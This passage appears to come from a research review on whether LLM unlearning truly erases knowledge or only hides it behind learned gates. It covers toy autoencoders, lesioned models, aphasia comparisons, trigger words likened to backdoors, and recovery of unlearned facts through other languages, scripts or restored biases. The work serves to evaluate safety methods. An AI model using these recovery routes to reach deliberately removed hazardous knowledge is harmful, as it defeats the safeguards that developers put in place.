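Unlearning erases or blocks a fact depending on which change lowers the combined forget and retain loss more easily, and there are general reasons to expect blocking.

### Why a block is cheaper than erasure

Suppose a model must forget Ana and remember Ben, two invented authors who both write historical novels. In the two-vector example, v₁ = (3, 0) raises the score for "historical", and now either name activates it with a coefficient of 2, which gives scores of (7, 1) for both authors. Deleting v₁ leaves (1, 1) for both. The forget loss falls, but the retain loss rises because the model has also lost Ben's genre. The retain loss therefore penalizes changes to anything that other answers use.

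The forget loss depends only on forget-set prompts, so training can lower it without changing the retain loss by making a change that acts only when Ana's name appears. The model already has a feature that recognises her name, because it needed one to answer questions about her. Training only has to connect that feature to something that lowers the answer's score. For example, adding a key-value pair whose key responds to "Ana" and whose value is (−10, 0) changes her scores from (7, 1) to (−3, 1). This reduces the probability of "historical" from 99.8% to 1.8% but leaves the original link from Ana to v₁ unchanged.

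Training could instead cut that link, which would truly erase the answer without affecting Ben. But a forget set of 20 TOFU authors contains 400 questions, and the model may hold each answer in several layers, whereas a block needs to recognise only 20 names. Cutting the link also leaves the probability of "historical" at 50%. Losses such as gradient ascent and NPO keep falling as the probability drops below that, so they push training to build something that opposes the answer. This may be part of why Skow and colleagues measured removal of more than 100%.

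Oddly, this means the model has to detect that a prompt is about Ana in order to withhold information about her, whereas a lesion doesn't need to detect anything.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives a theorem about gates that engineers add on purpose to a frozen model. A detector scores each input, and above some threshold an intervention blocks the answer. Suppose the detector misses a fraction ε_f of forget-set inputs and wrongly fires on a fraction ε_r of retained ones. If the block leaks nothing when it applies, then

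average leakage on the forget set ≤ ε_f · L_max

average harm on the retain set ≤ ε_r · U_max

where L_max and U_max are the worst possible values. With a perfect detector both are zero. By these two measures no erasure can do better, although every fact is still in the weights.

Near-perfect detectors are easy to build for some benchmarks, so a gate may need very little information. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote a filter for TOFU that searches the question and the answer for the full name of any forget-set author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. The filter caught every forget-set question when the forget set was 1% or 5% of the data, and 99.7% of them when it was 10%. It never blocked a retained question.

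Knowledge can also stay hidden at the model's last step. Only the differences between the final scores affect the probabilities, so (7, 1) and (12, 6) give the same answer. If moving the hidden state in some direction v raises every score equally, the output reveals nothing about whatever the model encodes along v. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into two bounds. Let S be the sensitive fact, R the hidden state, Z the output word, C the prompt, and ε the largest departure from an equal shift:

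I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. μ_S is the average position along v for each value of S, N measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. Only the first bound contains ε. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, but if N is three times τ², the hidden state still carries at least one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the fact and the prompt. It shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one.

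The gating argument has the same weakness, because it compares finished networks and largely leaves out how training reaches them. Training follows the slope of the loss from wherever it starts and may stop well short of the optimum. Some conditions can also favour erasure. If no retained answer uses the parts that hold a fact, deleting them does not increase the retain loss. If forget-set questions look just like retained ones, a detector is hard to build. And a method with no retain loss, such as plain gradient ascent, does not penalise damage to other knowledge. So the argument predicts a tendency, and the next step is to look at networks small enough for researchers to see what training did.

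### Wrappers around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, 2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one set-up, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and 0.1% for the number of b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a. The model apparently learned to count the a's and add one, since it did well on new strings only when they also had exactly one more b than a. Its accuracy on the original task of counting a's fell sharply.

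Jain and colleagues then looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve the original task. When they had fine-tuned the model gently, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it correspondingly worse at counting b's. They call such a small, removable addition a wrapper. Fine-tuning had built the wrapper, whereas the cells that suppressed the bilingual speaker's Arabic were there before her stroke.

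Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's hidden states. The probes could usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. The probes did worse when the model had seen few b-counting examples before fine-tuning and was fine-tuned with larger weight updates, at a tenth of the original learning rate rather than a hundredth. In that case, fine-tuning seems to have damaged the old skill as well as suppressing it.

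As a more realistic check, they trained small language models to write simple stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in three ways to leave twists out. At the lower learning rate, none removed much of the information about twists that a probe could find. At the higher rate, the result was similar but weaker.

The counting task was designed so that a small adjustment to the old skill would work, which limits how far the result generalises. A wrapper also need not be a gate, because the model was fine-tuned only to count b's, and nothing in that training favoured treating some inputs differently. But the experiments show that training can add a part that hides an ability, and Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, report signs of the same thing after unlearning in models with 3 billion parameters.

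### A signal hidden behind a bias

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, use a network in which every contribution to the output can be traced. It is an autoencoder, meaning that it compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a size between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder E squeezes the list into four hidden numbers h, and a decoder U produces the rebuilt list x̂:

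h = E·x

x̂ = ReLU(U·h + b)

ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and b holds a constant for each output, called its bias.

Sixteen features have to share four hidden numbers, so they overlap. In the main experiments, the encoder gives features A and B opposite directions on a single line, so removing B's direction from the hidden state removes A's too. For less extreme overlaps, Samanta and colleagues show that any linear edit that removes B completely and keeps A exactly must stretch some hidden states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This factor is 1.15 when ρ is −0.5 and about 7 when ρ is −0.99, and no such edit exists when ρ is −1.

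Once the network could rebuild its input, Samanta and colleagues trained it to stop reporting B by minimising

L = average of [ (1/16) · Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B² ]

The sum is the ordinary reconstruction error, and minimizing it keeps the other 15 outputs accurate. The last term penalizes any B output above zero. In the first experiment, the encoder was frozen and only the decoder and the biases were trained.

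A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a bias can hide B. Let z be the B output before ReLU. B of size m adds m to z, and A of size m subtracts m because it points the opposite way. Suppose training lowers the bias from −0.1 to −1.2 and changes nothing else.

| Input | z before | Output before | z after | Output after | Size of z after, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B of size 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
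| Neither | −0.1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A of size 0.8 | −0.9 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

After suppression, the output is zero for all three inputs. But z is still highest when B is present, so restoring the old bias makes the output respond to B again.

Samanta and colleagues measure this in the real network with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the B output is higher for a random input that contains B than for a random input that doesn't, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks, the suppressed output had an average AUROC of 0.505, because it was zero for almost every input. Restoring the single saved bias raised the average to 0.815. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

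That recovery is partial, but the output was imperfect even before suppression. In a separate set of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored. AUROC stays below 1 partly because A and B share a line. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same effect on the line as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can always tell them apart.

The last column of the table shows how a test for hidden knowledge can mislead. Taking the absolute value of z makes the silent output active again, and a tester who tried only inputs containing B could mistake this for recovery. But the output responds more strongly to A than to B. When Samanta and colleagues tried this on the 100 networks, AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance.

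With the encoder frozen, the loss is lowest when B's output shrinks to a seventeenth of its best value in the original task, not when B is completely silent. Shrinking the output doesn't change which inputs score higher, so AUROC would have stayed at 0.853. Training usually went past that solution into silence, so the lowest point of the loss alone is not a reliable guide to what training will do.

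The frozen encoder guaranteed that B would survive in the hidden state, but the experiment does show that most of the visible loss came from lowering a single bias. The lower bias blocks B on every input, so it isn't a gate. It did little harm elsewhere because nothing else used that output. A language model that must forget Ana's genre still has to produce the word "historical" for Ben. Lowering that word's score on every input would raise the retain loss, so the block has to depend on the input.

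### When the encoder can change too

Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression while also training the encoder, at different speeds relative to the decoder. They measured the length of B's encoding (how strongly the hidden state represents B) and trained a linear probe to detect B there.

| Encoder's learning rate, relative to the decoder's | Length of B's encoding | AUROC of the linear probe |
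|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

Training can destroy a feature as well as hide it. At the full rate, B's encoding shrank by about 99%, the linear probe did little better than chance, and restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501).

Most of the destruction of B's encoding came from the part of the loss that corresponds to the retain loss, which is surprising because the retain loss is supposed to protect shared features. Samanta and colleagues took networks with B already suppressed, unfroze the encoder, and trained it on only the other 15 outputs, with no term for B. B's encoding shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When they ran the same training with B always absent from the input, the encoding stayed at 0.2000. Training on B's own output alone left it at 0.1756.

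Their explanation is that B takes up space the other features need. B is independent of them, so it can't help to predict them, and it disturbs their outputs whenever it appears. If v is B's encoding, the error on the other outputs is

error(v) = error(0) + (σ² / n) · vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs in the average, and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to each direction in the hidden state. The second term is never negative, so shrinking v can only help, except in directions the other outputs ignore. This holds exactly only under simplifying assumptions, including that the rest of the network stays fixed, but it agrees with the experiment.

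The gating argument needs a correction because a retain loss protects only the parts of the network that retained answers use. It can weaken a feature they don't use, particularly in a crowded network where the feature interferes with those answers. In the example of the two authors, the retain loss protects v₁ because answers about Ben use it, but it doesn't protect a fact about Ana that is useful for nothing else.

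After the encoding shrank, a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, could still detect B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. This remaining signal was fragile. When Samanta and colleagues added a little random noise to the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.502, about chance, although the same noise had barely affected the probe before the encoder changed.

The results also depended on architecture. With a second trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, restoring the bias brought AUROC back to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, suppression made the outputs about twenty times smaller but left AUROC at 0.851, so the feature was still detectable. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way, and a 16-feature autoencoder would be weak evidence for that claim.

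### Forget-set words as triggers

If training adds a gate, so that the model disrupts its own answer when it sees certain words, those words should cause trouble wherever they appear, including in harmless questions. This prediction can be tested on full-size models. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, reach it by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants training examples that pair a trigger, perhaps an unusual word, with a chosen response. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

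On their account, the forget loss does this by accident. In RMU, the forget-set words become the trigger, and the response is the fixed random vector that training pushes their hidden states towards. The retain loss trains the model to behave normally on everything else.

Thaker and colleagues had already run a version of the test. They took MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. The original model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because one option was now easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%.

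Dang and colleagues extended the test to nine unlearning methods. One question asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve at a certain point. The answer is paralysis of the facial muscles, and the name of the virus is irrelevant. These are some of their results for Zephyr-7B. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | One wrong option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% |
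| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| NPO | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 53.5% | 24.9% |

All nine methods lost at least 7.8 points. The last model in the table did no better than guessing, although it had looked nearly intact on the ordinary test. RMU lost less here than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because Dang and colleagues trained their own version with their own settings.

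If unlearning had made a model generally fragile, any strange option might make it do worse, and the result would be weak evidence about triggers. Two further findings make this less likely. Dang and colleagues tried two-word phrases from the forget set, and those most typical of their source documents did the most harm. They also found that RMU models tended to do worse on the altered questions when the random vector used in training was longer, as one would expect if the words set off the trained response. Their mathematical analysis is less convincing because it treats the disturbance as random noise centred on zero, whereas RMU's target is one particular vector. But the accuracy results don't depend on that analysis.

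Loss of knowledge alone would not produce this pattern. If a model had no knowledge of SARS-CoV-2, the term would be a meaningless option, and the model could still choose the right answer. A patient who has lost the word "giraffe" should not fail a question about facial nerves just because "giraffe" is one of the options.

Thaker and colleagues compared unlearned models directly with a never-taught model by putting two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forget-set author and the other about a retained author. The never-taught model made up an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained towards "I don't know" replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. Gradient ascent was the exception, since its answers about retained authors were about as good in pairs as alone, though worse overall. This fits the gating argument, because gradient ascent has no retain loss and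 so nothing in its training favours a gate. It seems to have done diffuse damage instead, though one method on one benchmark is limited evidence for that.

The trigger result shows that the model still detects something about the forget set, but not how much. The filter that searches for authors' names detects every one of them but contains no information about their books. In principle, RMU could likewise have destroyed the model's knowledge of viruses and left it with a strong response to their names.

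Passing the test is also weak evidence of erasure. Dang and colleagues added small random noise to the retained examples' hidden states during unlearning, which made the models less sensitive to forget-set words. The "I don't know" model's score on the altered questions rose from 24.9% to 56.0%, while its accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed low, at 29.2%. They say the technique only blurs the trigger and doesn't erase the knowledge.

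### What happens to subtractivity

Researchers cannot assume by default that training only removes parts of a model (subtractivity), because fine-tuning can also add a part that hides an ability. When they study an unlearned model, they therefore need to ask what training added as well as what it removed.

Training doesn't always just add a gate. In the autoencoder, the result depended on which weights could change and how fast. This suggests that RMU at least partly hides knowledge, because it changes only three layers. The layers before them are identical to the original model's, so they still encode whatever they did about a forget-set prompt. A method that updates every layer at a high learning rate doesn't guarantee this.

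Double dissociations are also much weaker evidence in models than in patients. Suppose one training run stops the model from answering about Ana but not about Ben, and another run on the original model does the reverse. The same pattern in two patients would suggest that the two pieces of knowledge depend on different tissue. But the two models may each have only a block on one name, while knowledge about both authors still relies on the same v₁.

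## Deliberate lesions in language models: what real damage looks like

Setting some of a network's weights to zero, with no training afterwards, only removes something. It therefore satisfies the assumption of subtractivity, which clinicians have to make about brain damage and which unlearning often violates. Lesioned models show which symptoms damage alone can produce. If a symptom appears after unlearning but never after a lesion, it may be a sign that unlearning added a block.

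Hinton and Shallice used this method in 1991 on a small network they had built to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people replace a written word with one of related meaning. The lesioned network made similar errors. The recent studies damage general-purpose models that were not designed to reproduce a disorder.

### Silencing weights

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesioned five models of about 1 billion parameters each. Each layer of these models has four attention weight matrices and three feed-forward ones. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix in one layer to zero. The model then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which covers connected text, word and sentence comprehension, and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms.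 Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human responses the same way, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The lesioned models mostly got stuck repeating themselves. One of them, describing a scene, wrote over and over that the boy was pushing the girl. This may be partly because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

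The symptoms also clustered less in the models than they do in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists scored by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. This makes clinical methods harder to apply to models, because the clustering of signs is the best evidence clinicians have for separating storage deficits from access deficits.

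Roll and colleagues found that lesions in a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Larger networks seem to have spare capacity, so a damaged network can still score normally on a language test.

### Naming pictures with a damaged model

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared 278 stroke patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures as well as text. The test was the same for both: 175 pictures to name. The researchers damaged one layer of the model's language part at a time and left its vision part alone. Their lesion multiplies each affected weight by a random factor:

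new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Strictly speaking, this is not subtractive. Whenever ε falls below −1 the weight changes sign, which happens to about 18% of the affected weights at the lowest setting and 31% at the highest. Noise can therefore turn a 2 into a −2, as training can, but it does so at random and not around a chosen set of facts. It also came closer to the patients than pure removal did. In a preliminary comparison with 81 patients, noise reproduced the full error profile of 36.5% of them, against 26.5% and 6.7% for two ways of eliminating weights outright.

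Correct answers fell gradually, from 96.5% under the mildest damage to 0.6% under the heaviest. In between, the model made semantic errors, such as answering "corn" for a picture of peas, and with more damage it produced nonwords or no name at all.

Yang and colleagues sorted answers into seven categories. For 97.8% of patients, they found a lesion that matched the patient's counts in at least six categories, within the variation expected when a person retakes the test. They could pick the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. When they used the median over random draws of the noise, the figure fell to 55.8%. With only five randomly chosen settings per patient, it was 34.9%, compared with 25.8% when they broke the link between the categories. The model's errors do combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but much of the 97.8% match rate came from searching so many runs.

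The damage rarely produced formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat". They made up about 8.4% of answers at the most susceptible layer, whereas patients who mainly make this error produce it on about 38% of pictures. The errors that damage can cause depend on how the intact system worked. LLaVA builds words from chunks of spelling and does not index them by sound, which is probably why a failed retrieval seldom produces a similar-sounding word.

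*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether people and the model fail on the same pictures. For six of eight response categories, the model's rates per picture correlated with those of 88 patients at 0.32 to 0.50. For formal errors and for nonwords unlike the target, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted this split because the model has no stage that assembles sounds. Even the higher correlations leave at least three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and they may simply reflect that familiar words are easier for both the patients and the model.

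The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt that consistent failure on an item means its stored entry is lost. When the researchers split their 50 random draws of noise into two halves, the rates per picture correlated above 0.998 between the halves. Averaged over many lesions, the model fails on the same pictures no matter which units the noise hits. A model can thus miss an item repeatedly because the item is fragile, even if nobody deleted its entry, and clinicians can misread repeated failures on rare words in the same way.

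### When a model loses one language

The work on single languages began with Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. A neuron here is one key-value pair in a feed-forward network, and switching it off means holding its coefficient at zero for every input. Tang and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active in text from each of seven languages, turned these rates into shares p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

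entropy = −Σ p · log p

A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages scores about 1.95, and one that is active only in Chinese scores 0. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and switched them off one language at a time. GPT-4 then rated the largest Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
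|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Chinese and French dissociate fairly well. French and Spanish do not: switching off the Spanish neurons cost French 1.62 points and Spanish only 1.50.

One answer suggests that the model had lost a way of expressing its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. When asked in simplified Chinese characters to speak as a climber on the summit of Everest, the model without its simplified-Chinese neurons answered in a mixture of traditional characters and English, including one full English sentence saying that it had climbed the mountain. The location of the neurons fits this reading, because they are concentrated in the first and last layers, where, according to Tang and colleagues, the model converts each language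 into a shared form and back.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) switched off the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B that did most to move a language's hidden states into a form shared across languages. These were about 0.2% of the model's neurons. On questions the model could previously answer, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, 0.15 in Italian and 0.58 in Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons lowered the overlap by at most 0.04 in any language. If these neurons do what Tezuka and Inoue propose, damage to the input path can look very much like missing knowledge.

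Multiple-choice questions help separate knowledge from expression because the model picks an option instead of writing a sentence. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) switched off neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' method in a smaller Llama 2 model. Chinese accuracy fell from 34.7% to 34.1%, and Vietnamese accuracy rose slightly. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. The result would also make sense if these neurons mainly help the model write the language. However, the scores had little room to fall because they were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

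Le and Li then chose neurons by how much they contributed to the model's predictions. Switching off the Vietnamese set cut question-answering accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.2% to 22.3%, but it also cut accuracy in English from 45.8% to 35.2%. Switching off the English set lowered English accuracy by about the same amount, to 34.8%.

Other ablations suggest a shared store with smaller language-specific parts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) removed either the component shared by a model's languages or the remainder specific to one language. It identifies the shared component as the main carrier of facts, but removing one language's remainder made the model forget in that language alone. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), neurons tied to a culture but not to its language accounted for about 76% of the harm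 from switching off all of that culture's neurons.

When a lesion affects only one language, it more likely damaged a path to the knowledge than the knowledge itself. Clinicians infer that a patient's stored knowledge is intact if the patient can still reach it by some route. That inference therefore works reasonably well for lesioned models, though it may miss a smaller loss of knowledge in the affected language.

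### When a double dissociation means separate parts

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found clean double dissociations. In three models, they switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for each of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) and measured how much worse the models became at predicting all four. They then subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In Mistral 7B, the Chinese lesion raised the prediction loss on Chinese by 8.58, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5,300. The same lesion raised the loss on English by 0.013, which lowers that probability by about 1%.

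The results differed for school subjects. None of the 939,008 neurons passed the selectivity threshold. Lesions aimed at one subject lowered accuracy on it by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, but also lowered accuracy on the others by 3 to 8. Yet a linear probe identified a question's subject from the hidden states more than 85% of the time, so information that is easy to read can still be hard to remove separately. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text: Chinese and English share few tokens, whereas biology and physics questions in English share most of theirs.

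How clean even the clean cases look depends on what the researchers test. Switching off the code neurons also lowered accuracy on math word problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than random lesions did. Testing only the four kinds of text would not have shown this.

Even a perfect double dissociation shows only that each ability depends on something the other can do without. Suppose ability A uses parts 1 to 8 of a network, ability B uses parts 3 to 10, and either ability fails when it loses two of its parts. Removing parts 1 and 2 destroys A and spares B, and removing parts 9 and 10 does the reverse, although the abilities share six of their eight parts. Roll and colleagues recount that Plaut and Shallice went further in 1993, showing that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in a network with no separate modules.

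*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of sharing in 11 models. A search switched off attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component, until a classifier trained on patients' transcripts assigned the model's answer to a chosen type of aphasia. The two main targets were Broca's aphasia, which causes halting speech and broken grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia. The search then restored every head that wasn't needed for that result. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, and the total overlap was three times that expected by chance. A head whose removal made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

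The syndromes also did not carry over to new prompts. Nearly all the lesions still damaged the models' language, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended syndrome in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had selected sets of heads that gave the desired result on one story or one set of sandwich instructions. A researcher who tested only those prompts could have reported a double dissociation that did not hold on others.

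The effects of lesions may also depend on architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. As the lesions grew, scores on a clinical aphasia test fell steadily in both models. The effects of Broca and Wernicke lesions converged in the ordinary transformer and diverged in the mixture-of-experts model. But both effects were measured with the same overall score, so a difference between them does not establish a double dissociation.

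Researchers can therefore reasonably infer separate parts in a lesioned network if the pattern holds on fresh prompts, exceeds the effect of random lesions of the same size, and comes from lesions with little overlap. They can count the overlap directly, which clinicians can rarely do. Armstrong and colleagues' language lesions had almost no overlap, although choosing neurons for their selectivity makes low overlap likely from the start.

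### Telling a lesion from unlearning

No study appears to have lesioned one copy of a model, applied unlearning to another and run the same tests on both. The contrasts below come from separate experiments on different models and tasks, and some are only predictions.

| Sign | Lesioned models | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Measured: errors grow gradually with the size of the lesion | Expected: a gate switches between normal and blocked answers, depending on the input |
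| Spread | Measured: to related abilities, such as from Spanish to French or from code to mathematics | Measured: to harmless questions that contain a forget-set term |
| Wording | Measured: the kind of error changes with the prompt, but the damage remains | Measured: in some cases the loss nearly disappears in another script |
| Probability of the correct answer | Expected: about the level of a guess | Measured: often below that of a never-taught model |

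The last row is the most promising. According to *Compared to What?* (2026), unlearned models gave the correct answer far less probability than a never-taught model did, and this was the only signal that flagged every unlearned model in the study. Deleting v₁ in the two-vector example leaves the right and wrong answers equally likely, and a deletion has no particular tendency to push the right answer below the wrong one. With real lesions, the correct answer should be compared with equally plausible wrong ones, because a model stuck in a loop gives a low probability to every sensible answer.

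A very precise loss is also suspicious. Facts about 20 invented authors, all written in English, resemble school subjects more than languages. If Armstrong and colleagues' explanation extends to single facts, there may be no set of neurons whose removal would delete the facts about those authors and leave the model's other knowledge intact. A model that fails only on the forget set would then be more likely to contain a block suppressing those facts. Nobody has tested this prediction with lesions aimed at a forget set.

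*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* offers some indirect support, because it compared removing parts of models with adding a steering vector to intact ones. The vector was the average hidden state for patients' transcripts minus the average for healthy speakers' transcripts. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers from the steered models and in 1 of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. The deficit from steering was more specific and carried over better.

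The same experiments show that reversing a lesion's effect does not by itself prove suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses reversal as a test for image classifiers. It puts the original classifier's features back into the unlearned version and takes a return of the forgotten label as evidence that the features had only been suppressed. In the aphasia experiments, removing a lesion's own steering direction from the hidden states stopped the answer from showing the targeted type for 53 of 54 lesions. Removing a random direction did the same for 50 or 51. Most of the resulting answers were scrambled text. A reversal is evidence of suppression only if it brings back the correct answer and random changes of the same size do not.

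## Asking unlearned models through another language, script or image

A lesion that stops a model from answering in one language usually blocks access to the knowledge but leaves most of it in place. To test whether unlearning does the same, researchers teach a model new facts, make it unlearn them in one form, such as a single language, and then ask for them in others, such as another script or an image.

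### How much access remains

Skow and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They translated TOFU into 174 combinations of language and script, and taught it to three small multilingual models in 27 languages, using a fresh copy of the model for each language. They then trained each copy to unlearn a tenth of TOFU's authors in that same language. Their unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

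Their basic measurement is the average likelihood of the tokens in the correct answer. This number alone can be misleading, because a model may never have known the fact well in Kannada. They therefore report residual access, R, which is the share of the gain from teaching that remains after unlearning.

Take the question about Kalkidan Abera's genre, which the model had unlearned in Latin letters. Suppose that a never-taught model would give the correct answer a likelihood of 0.2 in either script. Then

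Latin letters: R = (0.001 − 0.2) / (0.538 − 0.2) = −0.59

Hindi script: R = (0.955 − 0.2) / (0.984 − 0.2) = 0.96

When asked in Hindi script, the model keeps 96% of what teaching added, but in Latin letters it does worse than if it had never learned the fact. The 0.2 is invented, but it barely affects the Hindi-script result. Using 0.5 instead would give an R of 0.94.

Skow and colleagues stopped each method as soon as it had removed 95% of the access in the trained language, so that no method could look thorough just by running longer. The averages below show removal (1 − R), except in the last column.

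| Method | Question and answer in the trained language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Share of other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |

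Translating only the question recovered little of the unlearned knowledge, but translating the answer as well recovered much more after RMU and SimNPO. For RMU, this may be because the training scrambles hidden states over the words of both the question and the answer, and a translated answer contains few of the words used in that training.

An average across languages can hide gaps in unlearning. On average, gradient difference left the model with less access to the material than a model that was never taught it. But it removed less than 90% of the original access in nearly three in ten languages, and about a quarter remained in the worst one.

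The percentages also don't show how little there was to remove on some routes. Teaching raised the likelihood of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of teaching and by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, but by only 0.09 when the answer was as well. If teaching raised the likelihood by 0.05 in some language and unlearning removed half of that, R would be 0.5, but the remaining gain would be only 0.025.

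Access also remains through widely used languages. After RMU, the most access remained through Russian for 27 of 70 models and through English for ten.

Skow and colleagues also tested the written answers of models that had learned the facts in six languages, using another model to judge whether the answers revealed those facts. After SimNPO in English alone, 55.3% of the answers still disclosed everything. Unlearning in all six languages lowered this to 13.7%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3.1% to 16.9%.

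### One language in two scripts

The Abera question is a single example, so Skow and colleagues repeated the contrast with 318 facts about 20 authors. Some models unlearned the facts from questions in Hindi script, and others from the same questions in Latin letters. The answers were always in Hindi script. Unlearning raised the prediction loss on the correct answer much more when the test question used the same script as the unlearning questions. The difference was 6.05 for SimNPO, which corresponds to a probability about 420 times lower, and 8.26 for RMU.

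This comparison rules out one clinical explanation for a spared route, that it is just an easier way into a damaged store. In Lambon Ralph and Howard's network, this is why performance was better with pictures than with words after damage to a single store. If Hindi script were just the easier way in, the model would do better in it whichever script the unlearning used, but the loss followed the script of the unlearning questions.

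This result seems to conflict with the table, in which translating only the question left less than a tenth of the access. The Hindi runs all stopped after 100 updates, whereas the runs in the table stopped at a fixed level of forgetting. The Hindi models may therefore have had a narrower block that further training would have widened. The result also does not show whether training cut the connection from one script or reversed it. A prompt containing both scripts would distinguish the two, as in the two-vector example.

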